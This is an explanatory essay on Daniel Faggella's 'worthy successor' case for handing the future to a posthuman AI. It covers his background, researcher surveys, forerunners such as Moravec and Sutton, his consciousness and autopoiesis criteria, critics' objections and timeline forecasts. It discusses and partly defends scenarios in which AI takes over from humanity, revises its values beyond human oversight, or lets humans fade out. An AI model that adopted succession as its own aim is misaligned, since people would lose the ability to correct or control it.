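# Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" case for a posthuman AI future

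## Who is Daniel Faggella, and where did the idea of a worthy successor come from?

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcast host, argues that artificial general intelligence should aim to create a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He fears that companies and countries racing one another will build an unworthy successor instead, and he wants governments to coordinate to prevent that.

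Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. "Posthuman" describes minds, biological or artificial, that are too different from present humans to count as human. Examples could include a person who had gradually merged with a machine or an AI with no biological ancestry. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. It takes human intentions as the standard, whereas Faggella asks what a mind would have to be like before humans would be right to stop setting the standard.

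Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. People who hold it may agree on little else. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price has called the technologists in this camp "cheerful apocalyptics", content to see machines surpass and even eliminate us. Faggella fits the definition, though it is less clear that the nickname suits him. When Robert Wright interviewed him in *AI After Us* (2026), they spent about six minutes on whether he is a successionist at all. His support is conditional, since he would welcome the right successor but regard the wrong one as a disaster.

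### From psychology to market research

Faggella was a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, where he studied cognitive science and positive psychology, the study of what makes human lives go well. In *Conscious AI*, a February 2016 editorial for Emerj, he traces his thinking about "awake" machines to those years. He credits essays by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with neuroscience research on connecting brains to electronics. He says the subject had more or less consumed him since the end of 2012.

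The editorial argues that consciousness is what ultimately matters morally. Kicking a vacuum cleaner may hurt the kicker's foot, but it doesn't matter to the vacuum cleaner as it would to a dog. People may become able to create consciousness in machines and then expand it exponentially, past the awareness of animals and perhaps of humans. If so, Faggella reasons, nothing conceivable has greater ethical weight than creating consciousness digitally.

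This argument is about how much is at stake. Someone who thought that conscious machines should never exist could accept all of it, since creating misery on a vast scale would matter greatly too. The case for a successor needs at least two more premises: that a richer consciousness has some claim to direct the future, and that our attachment to our own kind does not override that claim. Faggella did not defend either in 2016, though he was already writing about machines that might supersede us.

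Faggella also did not expect to make a living from ethics. Helping executives decide where to spend money on AI is a business, he observed in the same editorial, "whereas dealing in ethics is not". He had started TechEmergence as a site of articles and interviews about emerging technologies, and he financed it by selling an e-commerce company for a seven-figure sum. In 2018, after narrowing its coverage to AI, he renamed it Emerj. He declined a web address ending in ".ai", partly because he expected the term to fade and partly because he did not want to rule out covering neurotechnology, which he thought ethically important. That interest persists in his later work, where the posthuman future may come through altered brains as well as software.

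Emerj studies how companies adopt AI. Its analysts list the uses of AI in a sector such as banking or pharmaceuticals, look for those that have worked in real organisations, and advise clients on what to buy or build. In 2018 the company estimated that nearly 70% of the firms selling "AI" to other businesses were probably not using any. A speaker's biography for MGES's 2026 conference, *Future of AI for B2B Media*, describes Emerj as a marketing partner to Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and others. Faggella therefore knows the industry well, and he also has a commercial tie to some of the firms whose race he wants governments to restrain.

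The source for the talks to international bodies listed in Faggella's biographies is his own company, Emerj. It published a photograph of him speaking at the United Nations in Geneva on AI and defence, and named the World Bank and INTERPOL among organisations it had worked with. His case for a worthy successor depends little on these talks.

Near the end of the 2018 announcement, Faggella told business readers that the company exists to serve a "cause". He expected AI, within 30 to 60 years, either to remake human experience or to lead to intelligence that rivals or surpasses ours. He asked how leaders could prevent an arms race between the most powerful countries and companies. He also asked what he called the species dominance question, which is whether humanity should keep AI as a tool forever or gradually let go and allow it to develop far beyond our understanding. Both halves of his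 present thesis appear in the announcement as questions, though he guessed that only a handful of his readers cared about them yet.

### The surveys of researchers

Faggella also asked researchers about the long term. In 2015 he asked 33 of them, many of whom had been guests on his interview programme, when they believed, with 90% confidence, that AI would be capable of self-aware consciousness. Emerj's *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?* gives that wording. The choices ran from "before 2021" to "likely never", and eight researchers picked 2036–2060.

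The comments that Emerj printed beside the respondents' names are more informative than the dates. The inventor Stephen Thaler said that conscious machines already existed, and he held a patent on the method. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, replied that nobody can detect or test for consciousness, so nobody has reason to invest in building it. Danko Nikolić, a brain researcher, thought that machines could approach human consciousness but never reach it, because they lack a body that feels hunger or fear. Some respondents had in mind a system that keeps a model of itself and others meant felt experience, so a tally of their answers combines predictions about different things.

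Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the answer most relevant to Faggella's later thesis. He considered subjective self-awareness possible and "not even particularly challenging", but thought people could choose whether to build it into intelligent machines. If Bengio is right, a machine might outdo us at everything while having no experiences of any value, which is one reason to ask about a successor's worth separately from its power.

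The company, by then renamed Emerj, later published *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, a survey about the point at which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. Emerj interviewed 32 researchers with doctorates, almost all of them in AI.

| Expected date of the singularity | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Before 2060 | 45% |
| Between 2060 and 2100 | 17% |
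| After 2100 | 17% |
| Probably never | 21% |

The most popular single period was again 2036–2060, with 24%. These percentages fit 29 answers exactly and cannot come from 32, so three people presumably gave no date and the "largest group" was seven researchers.

The 29 respondents were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on the share expecting a singularity this century. Emerj warned that people who take the singularity seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. It also quoted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had dismissed a similar earlier questionnaire by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom as biased and a waste of time. Surveying a few dozen invited experts can show that an opinion has serious adherents and what their reasons are, but not how common the opinion is among researchers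 in general.

Emerj also thought its respondents were more bullish than Müller and Bostrom's, partly because it misread the earlier survey. In that survey, the median date by which respondents were 90% confident of human-level AI was 2075. Emerj took this to mean that half of them thought it 90% likely that such AI would arrive only after 2075, which is a much more pessimistic forecast. The same respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040.

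Both polls record what some well-informed people thought before large language models changed the discussion. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a larger survey from 2024, in which 25% of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. The early polls convinced Faggella that the transition might happen within a lifetime, but they could not show whether it would be good.

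### The forerunners

Others had welcomed a posthuman future before Faggella. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a hostile essay published in The New Atlantis in the early 2000s, described a small and accomplished group in AI and robotics who looked forward to an age of post-biological life. It described their prediction that humanity would end as less remarkable than their "wholehearted advocacy of that result".

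The roboticist Hans Moravec is the best known of the early advocates. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that culture had overtaken genes as the main carrier of evolution, and that machines would in time maintain and improve themselves without our help. He thought we should see them as offspring of our minds rather than our bodies, and expect them to outgrow us as children do. He also thought people could join them, and described how a surgeon might transfer a mind into a computer piece by piece.

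Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, saw the same prospect and expected a war over it. *The Artilect War* (2005) divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines and see doing so as a cosmic destiny, and "Terrans", who will fight to stop them because the machines might exterminate us. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, though he predicted that the conflict would kill billions. He was already calling the dispute "species dominance" before Faggella used the phrase with his business readers in 2018.

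Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), has made the case most compactly. In a 2023 talk titled *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority or consensus governs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

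Like all of them, Faggella believes that humanity's present form is not the final purpose of intelligence, but he adds the condition that its successor must be worthy. He holds that successors could differ enormously in value, which gives people a reason to delay building a mind cleverer than their own. He also holds that people still have some influence over which successor they get, which makes it useful to ask whether succession should happen. He must therefore reject Sutton's opening premise, or at least hope that governments can make it false for long enough. He must also explain what makes a successor worthy, a question that Moravec's family metaphor had made easy to skip.

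*Why I am not a successionist* challenges the metaphor with a different one. Humans did evolve from apes, but suppose instead that chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas had become very clever and very good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The llamas might be admirable, but they would not be the chimpanzees' descendants in any sense that should console the chimpanzees. The critic grants that a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were nearly certain, but disagrees with Faggella about choosing one when humanity could have carried on.

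### The Trajectory and the symposia

Emerj sells research to companies, so Faggella makes this argument elsewhere. His main outlet is *The Trajectory*, a podcast and YouTube channel on which he asks leaders in technology, policy and AI research, in his words, "the hard questions about what's after man". One series is about how to govern AGI. Another, Worthy Successor, is about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. Its thirtieth episode was an interview with Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California San Diego. Guests on the programme include Bostrom, Bengio, the biologist Michael Levin and the ethicist Peter Singer.

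Guests do not necessarily endorse Faggella's view. Bratton, for instance, treats intelligence as a planetary-scale process that technology and evolution shape together, which is quite different from picking a single heir. Still, many prominent guests have had to say in the interviews what they would want to exist after us, a question that AI risk specialists can otherwise put off. Faggella also publishes essays, holds live discussions with his guests, and posts diagrams on social media. His best-known diagram is a grid that sorts people by how they want AGI governed and how far beyond humanity they want intelligence to go.

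In June 2025 about 100 people attended Faggella's Worthy Successor symposium in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). Faggella said that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and that he organised the event because incentives keep the big laboratories quiet on the subject. Drawing on a Wired report, Tangermann writes in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* that speakers discussed whether AI could discover universal values unknown to humans. Faggella drew on Spinoza and Nietzsche in urging people to look for value that nobody has yet found. He told Wired that the gathering was, if anything, an advocacy group for slowing AI down.

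Tangermann thought the whole exercise was largely fantastical, given how often the language models of the day failed at basic tasks. That objection has become much less convincing, and it never addressed what an AGI ought to be like if someone did build one. At a second symposium, held in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, the former congressman Brad Carson replied more bluntly that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing", as Vox quoted him in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

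## What would make an AI a worthy successor?

Carson's reply leaves no room for a machine that deserves to be more than a tool. Faggella thinks such a machine is possible. In his essay *A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI*, he defines it by whether someone would gladly let it take over from humanity. Two people could accept that definition and still disagree about every machine ever built, so Faggella also needs an argument about what is valuable. It runs roughly as follows:

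1. Humans are not the only beings with moral value.
2. Life has kept producing new powers, and new kinds of value along with them.
3. Humans in their present form are unlikely to be the peak of this process.
4. It is good for the process to continue.
5. So the future should go to whatever can best carry it on.

### Potentia and cosmism

Faggella calls these powers potentia, a Latin word he takes from Spinoza. Spinoza thought that each thing strives to persist, and that its potentia is its power to do so. Faggella extends the idea from single beings to life as a whole, comparing life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a while. A bacterium can swim towards sugar. Later organisms could also see, fly, remember and do algebra, and minds after us may have powers we can no more imagine than a bacterium can imagine algebra.

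Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes potentia as "the spark of life" and thinks Faggella sees our replacement as something like a divine mandate. This reading makes potentia more mystical than it has to be. A biologist could list the powers of an octopus without believing in a spark of life. The claim that our replacement is mandated goes beyond the idea of potentia and needs its own defence.

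Cosmism, in this debate, is the view that intelligence should grow beyond humanity and into the universe. Faggella calls his version "axiological cosmism", after axiology, the study of value, because he wants value to spread, not just machinery. Cosmism is easy to confuse with cosmicism, the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's belief that humanity is insignificant in an indifferent universe. *Cosmicism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends Lovecraft's outlook as a corrective to human-centred AI. Faggella also wants to move humans out of the centre, but he thinks that something matters on a cosmic scale.

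### Testing the steps

Most people already accept that humans are not the only beings with moral value, since they think it wrong to torture a dog. Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that the eternal home of all moral value will not be "opposable thumbs", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Sutton sees nothing sacred about human DNA either, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Neither remark shows that humans would matter less if something better existed. If the capacity to think and feel makes a being valuable, we keep our value however many cleverer beings exist. Futurism accuses people like Faggella of treating humanity as an expendable stepping stone while presupposing that conscious, intelligent beings are important. That presupposition makes it hard to defend treating humanity as expendable, though the two views don't strictly contradict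 each other, because humans might have only a small share of what is important.

Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist who created Mathematica, has a more radical doubt. In Faggella's notes on their interview, Wolfram suggests that ideas such as goodness, suffering and moral progress may apply only to humans as they now are. If he is right, "worthier than humanity" means nothing outside human judgement, and a person choosing a successor is only applying human taste. Faggella's case depends on there being real value that no human has yet discovered, though someone can care about dogs without believing in such value.

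The claim that life keeps producing new powers is partly historical. John Smart, a futurist whom Faggella has also interviewed, thinks that intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital cognition. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the apparent climb can be explained without any upward drive. In his account, life began close to the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so lineages that changed at random had more room to become more complex than to become simpler. Bacteria stayed simple and continued to thrive, and cave fish lost their eyes. Gould's account allows for cleverer minds in future, but gives no reason to think that the universe is directed towards producing them. New powers have also brought new kinds of misery, because memory allows animals to grieve and planning allows them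 to torture.

Faggella could say that it would be good for the process to continue because powers are good in themselves. But then a virus that evolves a new way into human cells has improved the world a little, which is hard to believe. He could say instead that powers are good because of the experiences and achievements they make possible. This is much more plausible, but then only the experiences and achievements count, and an expansion of powers that led to none of them, or to agony, would not be good. Spinoza held that joy is a being's passage to greater power, but he also held that each thing strives on its own behalf. A human who followed him would try to increase human power, and would have no obvious reason to make way for anything else.

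A stronger argument appeals to hindsight. Most of us think it would have been a terrible mistake for a committee of fish to halt evolution 400 million years ago, although nobody could have explained to the fish what they would be missing. By the same reasoning, we should hesitate to halt the process at ourselves. Michael Johnson, another of Faggella's guests, thinks that human experience occupies a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

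But we are the winners of that history, so we are likely to approve of it. The fish also could not have known whether Mozart or something dreadful would follow them. Their example shows that a mind can be blind to goods that really exist. That is a reason not to close off the future permanently, but not a reason to think that whatever comes next will be good.

Even if it would be good for the new beings to exist, they should not necessarily be in charge. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a critique of the movement, imagines an ideal forest with peach trees, glowing mushrooms, walkways in the canopy and no mosquitoes. Its author would love such a forest to exist, but would not want to replace all forests with it. Faggella can accept part of this, because a universe with many kinds of mind contains more potentia than a universe with one. But control is harder to share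 than land, because a successor that determines the future path of life also determines how much of the existing life remains.

### The eternal hominid kingdom

The alternative Faggella dislikes most is what he calls the "eternal hominid kingdom," in which humans in their present form rule forever and AI only serves them. He objects that this would make the wishes of one species, at one moment in its development, the final purpose of everything intelligence could ever do. He objects to alignment for the same reason when its only goal is to keep machines obedient to those wishes.

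Some people do want roughly what he describes. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that the most neglected long-term goal is keeping humanity human. But few opponents of succession want everything to stand still. Danaher (2021), a philosopher who studies how values may change, points out that human values vary across time and place. If humans still govern civilisation in a million years, they might care about things that would baffle us. Faggella's label covers both people who would forbid all change and people who want humans to decide how fast it happens, and his argument is much stronger against the first group.

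An aligned AI need not obey people's present wishes either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects this process to leave nearly all of the universe for the welfare of other minds, because the universe is so large that selfish desires would be satisfied almost at once.

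This reply poses a dilemma for Faggella. If the undiscovered values are good, well-informed humans should eventually endorse them, and an AI aligned with extrapolated human values would pursue them. If no human would endorse them even after ideal reflection, it is unclear why anyone should call them good. His best answer is that reflection isn't enough. A chimpanzee that thought for a million years would still not appreciate algebra, because that would take a different brain. But if the extrapolation may change the brain as well, it ends in a posthuman mind, and the two sides would then disagree mainly about whether humans must approve each step.

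### Consciousness and autopoiesis

According to Wired's report of the June 2025 symposium, Faggella said a successor must have two traits: consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to evolve and generate new experiences. He also discussed two necessary traits with Wright in January 2026, after a separate exchange about whether it matters if AI is sentient.

He requires consciousness because, as he argued in 2016, a galaxy of brilliant machines without it might contain no more value than a galaxy of rocks. He requires autopoiesis because he thinks that most value is still undiscovered and that a mind that stopped changing would never find it.

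The requirement of consciousness is hard to reconcile with potentia. If the growth of powers is what ultimately matters, consciousness is one power among many, and an unconscious machine with enough other powers ought to qualify. If consciousness is what ultimately matters, potentia is valuable only as a means to richer experience. Faggella seems to treat both as ultimately valuable, which makes his view more plausible but less unified than the word "potentia" suggests.

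One of the two traits would be much easier to observe than the other. People could watch a machine repair itself, invent new sciences and take up goals that nobody gave it, but they could not watch it feel anything. Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, discussed with Faggella how a fluent chatbot can convincingly imitate consciousness without being conscious. Closer To Truth's *AI Mimics and AI Children* is more optimistic about detecting consciousness in general. It argues that if we found a planet whose inhabitants wrote epic poetry and founded institutes to describe their own sensations, we would be preposterously egocentric to suppose that only Earthlings are conscious, and we would not need a "consciousness-o-meter" to know it. The inference works for aliens because, unlike language models, they did not learn to talk about feelings by copying us. A machine that described an inner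 life without having had any human descriptions to imitate would be more convincing, but nobody trains capable systems that way.

Biologists use "autopoiesis" more strictly than Faggella does. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who introduced the word, used it for systems that continually produce their own parts, as a cell makes its own membrane. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes seriously the idea that consciousness depends on being alive in something like this sense. If it does, Faggella's two traits are more closely connected than he implies, and software on ordinary chips may never have either. His successor would then have to come through biology, perhaps through altered brains.

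We can ask whether either of two imaginary AIs would be a worthy successor. Forge cures diseases, settles other star systems, redesigns itself every week and discovers mathematics that no human can follow, but it has no conscious experience. Lull's conscious experience is richer and happier than any human's, but Lull has stopped developing. It last had a new thought a thousand years ago and will never have another.

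Forge fails Faggella's test because, although it has more potentia than humanity in nearly every respect, nobody would be there to benefit if it replaced us. Lull fails too, though people's intuitions about it are more divided. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* questions whether futures of this sort are as good as some effective altruists believe. One of its examples is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Faggella answers that Lull has given up the search too early, but this assumes there is something left to find. If Lull had already explored every kind of experience and settled on the best, it would be wise to refuse to change.

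Forge also shows that Faggella's definition combines two requirements that a mind could meet separately. A successor is supposed to be supremely valuable, and it is supposed to steer. Forge might govern a galaxy full of happy, conscious beings better than any of them could, in which case its own lack of feeling would hardly matter. A mind with magnificent experiences, meanwhile, might govern carelessly. Faggella could reply that something that feels nothing cannot be trusted to recognise what is good for those who do feel. He may be right, but that is a claim about competence, and it doesn't follow from the claim that consciousness is valuable.

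### The moral singularity

A machine that passes both tests is conscious and keeps developing, so it will probably revise its values as it learns. Human morals change slowly enough to follow. For example, people argued for generations before most countries abolished slavery. A machine that can improve its own mind might make a comparable change in an afternoon and a larger one by evening. Faggella uses the term "moral singularity" for the point at which humans can no longer follow or predict these changes.

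His own criteria make this problem worse. If the designers fix the machine's values permanently, it cannot discover new ones, so it fails the test of autopoiesis. If they let its values change, their judgement that it is worthy holds only for the values it had when they examined it. A machine that loves humans and music could care about neither a few days later. It might have excellent reasons that no human could understand, or it might have gone wrong, and outside observers could not tell which.

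Faggella's answer, so far as he has one, is that people should slow the AI race and learn much more about consciousness and value before they build anything they cannot take back. He can add that nobody has to predict where a successor will end up, because his criteria concern the kind of mind that does the searching. Parents can similarly tell a good education from a bad one without knowing what their children will believe at fifty. But the comparison is weaker than he needs, because people have seen billions of children grow up, and children have human brains.

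Danaher proposes a more systematic approach he calls axiological futurism, the study of how values may change in future. He argues that people can model the range of values a civilisation might adopt and ask what would move it from one set to another. This might show, for example, which pressures make concern for weaker beings disappear. But nearly all the evidence comes from human societies, so the method would be least reliable for the posthuman minds Faggella describes.

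Some would therefore keep a bias towards humans as insurance. A developer who believed that intelligence is the source of all value would hand the world to Forge. Even a crude rule of preferring humans would prevent that mistake while people worked out what they value. The rule's drawback is delay, which Faggella wants anyway.

### Rival tests

Because Faggella's definition leaves the standard open, his guests have proposed a wide range of criteria. His episode list includes interviews titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", with the astronomer Martin Rees, and "A Successor Must be Adaptive", with the economist Robin Hanson. In Faggella's *Kristian Rönn*, the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn prefers a blissful successor that has left Darwinian competition behind.

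Faggella's *Joscha Bach* is about building an AGI "to play the longest games". Bach, a cognitive scientist, thinks of agents as playing games of different lengths. In a short game, an agent can gain by cheating and leaving. In a long one, it has to live with the consequences, so it has reason to cooperate and to preserve the conditions that keep the game going. This idea has a practical advantage over Faggella's because people can observe how far ahead a system plans without first solving the problem of consciousness. But a stable tyranny can also plan for the long term, and survival alone is a poor measure of worth because bacteria would rank highest by it.

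If each of these slogans were the whole test, the two imaginary AIs would do as follows.

| Test | Forge (capable, feels nothing) | Lull (conscious, no longer developing) |
|---|---|---|
| Faggella: conscious and autopoietic | Fails | Fails |
| Rees: conscious | Fails | Passes |
| Rönn: blissful | Fails | Passes |
| Hanson: adaptive | Passes | Fails |
| Bach: plays the longest games | Probably passes | Probably fails |

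Both AIs would pass some expert's test, which is alarming if a single company might end up applying only one of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* considers individuality, which Faggella's two traits leave out. Scott Alexander would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and he wonders whether many copies of one model would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also looks for art, philosophy and curiosity, but warns that some of these prove little. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would study physics, because physics helps it make them. The same warning applies to autopoiesis, since a machine may keep acquiring new powers to serve a very dull goal.

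Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, have a more conservative successor in mind than Faggella does. They think that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. If we went extinct anyway, they would want a successor able to preserve humanity's value and pass it on. Faggella instead wants a successor that finds values humans never had.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI alignment, doubts that we should be looking for a single heir. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith* (2025), he describes the successor as a wiser civilisation, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and stay truer to what is good. This deals with the moral singularity better than Faggella does, because the judges improve along with the thing they are judging. Carlsmith isn't defending the eternal hominid kingdom. He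 has written about the dangers of wanting to control the future, and in an interview with Dwarkesh he discussed gentleness towards artificial minds. A wiser civilisation might still decide to hand power to something posthuman, but it would understand that decision better than we would now. Faggella's most likely objection is the practical one that another country may build Forge while the first is waiting to become wise.

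### Maximising a single measure

Any single measure of value seems to give absurd results when maximised. If the measure is pleasure, the best universe is one filled with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If it is the number of distinct powers, a machine could raise the score indefinitely by inventing slightly different ways to open a jar.

A simple example shows where the absurdity comes from. Suppose three goods have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and must share a fixed stock of resources. If value rises in direct proportion to the resources spent on each good, the best policy is to spend everything on the first. If value instead rises with the logarithm of the resources, each extra unit spent on a good adds less value than the one before, and the best policy is to keep all three goods, giving them a half, a third and a sixth of the resources.

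Faggella can therefore reply that potentia was never a single quantity. It includes many different powers, some of which don't exist yet, and a universe left with only one of them would have very little potentia. This is a good reply to the jar-opening machine, but it leaves him with nothing precise to compare. To say that one varied universe is better than another, he would need to know how much each power counts and how quickly its returns diminish, and nobody can assign weights to powers that haven't been imagined yet.

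Treating worthiness as a pass mark would not let Faggella prefer the machine without ranking the candidates. If a successor only had to be conscious and keep developing, Forge and Lull would both be ruled out, but humanity would pass because it is also conscious and still developing. Faggella would still have to show that the machine would be better than us, which requires comparing the two.

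## What does Faggella expect to happen to people?

In a podcast interview that Sutner describes in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella said that humanity would most likely "fade out" not long after AGI arrives. He doubted that people would have much control over this, but thought they might manage "a nice way of bowing out".

Faggella predicts that people will be replaced, and he separately recommends that they coordinate so that whatever replaces them is worthy. Headlines about technologists who hope AI will wipe out humankind conflate the two. Predicting an outcome isn't the same as recommending it, just as a doctor who tells a patient that an illness is terminal isn't recommending death.

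Still, the recommendation depends heavily on the forecast. If humanity is bound to fade, people give up little that they could have kept by choosing a good successor, but they might give up everything if humans could otherwise stay in charge for another million years.

Faggella gave two reasons for the forecast when he spoke to the technology journalist John Koetsier. One is that everything before us has "attenuated", so he suspects that we must too. Most species that ever lived are extinct, but they usually lasted a long time. If a mammal species lasts about a million years on average, its chance of dying out in any given century is roughly 1 in 10,000. Natural history therefore gives us good reason to expect that humans will die out eventually, but hardly any reason to expect it soon after AGI.

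The other reason is about power. Faggella told Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella* that we don't let goldfinches set criminal law or reroute our sewers, and he thinks our opinions would be just as useless to a vastly greater mind. The comparison makes it plausible that humans would lose control, but species with no say in human decisions have had different fates. Goldfinches are still common, while people hunted passenger pigeons to extinction. Whether humans would also disappear depends on what the successor wants and how many resources keeping them would take.

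### How soon?

In 2018 Faggella allowed 30 to 60 years for AI to transform human life. He later thought there might be much less time. When Koetsier said he looked forward to seeing how things developed over the next 5 to 30 years, Faggella replied, "We may only have two or three." The conversation dates from 2024, since he mentions an interview with Bengio that Emerj (2024) previewed that March. He gave no probability and was saying goodbye at the time, so it would be unfair to hold him to the exact year.

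The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave more specific forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. These forecasts are based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

| Source and year | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Faggella, 2018 | AI remakes human experience or rivals human intelligence | 2048–2078 |
| Faggella, 2023 | Brain enhancement is viable and possibly commonplace | By about 2043 |
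| Faggella, 2024 | "We may only have two or three" years | 2026 or 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

None of these gives a date for the end of humanity. An AI could outperform every expert without humanity fading out, and "not too long" after AGI could mean five years or fifty.

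But the newer forecasts change the order of events. In 2023 Faggella thought that enhancing human brains was unlikely within five years but might become common within twenty. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, people will meet it with unenhanced brains. Any serious enhancement would come afterwards, probably with the AI's help, and people would rely on its goodwill to get it.

### Going in

Faggella uses the phrase "We are going in" for the move from physical to digital life. He expects it to begin with AI companionship, and told Sutner and Esther Ajao, co-hosts of TechTarget's podcast, that most of us will have an AI agent to interact with all the time.

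Faggella expects immersion to come next. He told Koetsier that screen time may be near its peak, because people have to sleep, but that algorithms choose a growing share of what people see. He expects algorithms to soon create that content too, individually for each viewer. He would like to see a purple sky and a dragon outside his window instead of Boston getting dark. He thinks this needs little new technology, except perhaps better headsets.

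In an essay for Emerj on generative AI and human reward systems, Faggella explains why people would stay in such a place. He compares us to the Australian jewel beetle, whose males tried to mate with brown beer bottles because the bottles had the right colour and texture. Our own substitutes are still unreliable, because a television show may be dull or music may fail to calm us before bed. A system that watched each user's reactions could succeed much more often. It could provide friends who have no motives of their own, a romantic partner who never leaves, and crowds to applaud a scientific discovery that the user hasn't really made. In Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, Faggella uses the term "husk" for the stage at which people spend most of their time plugged in.

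After that, he expects people to change their brains. Faggella thinks our inherited drives will become obsolete, just as riding horses did when engines arrived, after at least 5,000 years. A country whose citizens had an engineered appetite for work could outcompete one whose citizens preferred games. Other people might want permanent happiness, though he worries that it would leave them unmotivated unless engineers also raised their motivation. The first countries to adopt enhancement would have a choice, but their rivals would have to follow or lose. Faggella also expects humans with very different drives to fight more, so his policy ideas include an international moratorium.

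Many transhumanists hope that brain-computer interfaces and uploading (copying a mind into a computer) will let people keep up with AI. Faggella told Koetsier that merging with godlike minds is a "sparkling and lovely vision", but that you need a "childlike belief" in your own specialness to think you would contribute anything. He thinks brain-computer interfaces may help people build AGI and ensure that it is conscious, but he sees no good way for humans to stay relevant once AGI exists.

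Faggella sees these technologies mostly as a transition to something that isn't human. At best, he hopes a great posthuman intelligence would be charitable enough to let his uploaded mind occupy a "sugar cube" of computing hardware. He would enjoy a trillion years of posthuman bliss there in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until the intelligence found a more productive use for the cube.

We shouldn't take the numbers literally, because they would require the simulation to run about 1.5 quadrillion times faster than ordinary life. Neurons signal on a scale of about a millisecond, and in each simulated millisecond light would travel only about the width of an atom, so the parts of a mind spread across a sugar cube couldn't exchange signals fast enough. If we slowed the simulation until light could cross a one-centimetre cube once per simulated millisecond, six hours would still provide about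 20,000 years of experience.

One-centimetre cubes of hardware for eight billion people would fill about three Olympic swimming pools. A mind with computers the size of planets would hardly miss that space, so it would be odd for it to stop keeping people happy. If it deleted everyone to recover the space, we might reasonably doubt that it was worthy. Faggella could reply that even this little space has better uses, but he also wants the future to contain many kinds of mind, and ours is one. Since keeping us would take so little, a worthy successor that let humanity fade out would probably be choosing to do so.

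He hasn't always written as though nobody would be left. When he launched his podcast in Emerj's *Introducing ‘The Trajectory’*, he asked how we could hand a stable relationship between humans and machines to "future generations", presumably including human ones.

### Lotus eaters and world eaters

People would enter virtual worlds for different reasons. Faggella contrasts "lotus eaters", who retreat into engineered pleasure, with "world eaters", who seek power in the physical world. The first name alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which sailors who eat the lotus forget about going home. The Emerj essay on reward systems uses plainer names. "Escapists" live for pleasure in virtual worlds, "Contributors" do useful work there, and "Substrate Controllers" own the hardware and software on which everyone else depends.

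This division leads to his substrate monopoly thesis. He predicts that, for the rest of this century, the most powerful countries and organisations will compete only for control of the computers that house human experience and artificial intelligence, and that whoever controls those computers will control human destiny.

The lotus eaters make the world eaters stronger. A lotus eater who moves her friendships and entertainment into a virtual world gives its owner, a world eater, money, attention and a detailed record of what she wants. The owner can use all three to make the world more attractive and draw in more people. She has stopped building anything outside it and would lose most of what she cares about by leaving, so the owner gains power over her without having to conquer her. Faggella warns that the owner could unplug her or make her play games that produce training data.

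In 2023 Faggella thought that the companies closest to users, such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, were best placed to win. He compared AI hardware makers to people who sold shovels in the gold rush and earned a safe living but not the biggest fortunes. Model developers seemed stuck between the two, since they relied on other companies for both hardware and users. He thought governments were slow and short of AI talent, but they had military power and might offer a developer a defence contract that it "could not refuse".

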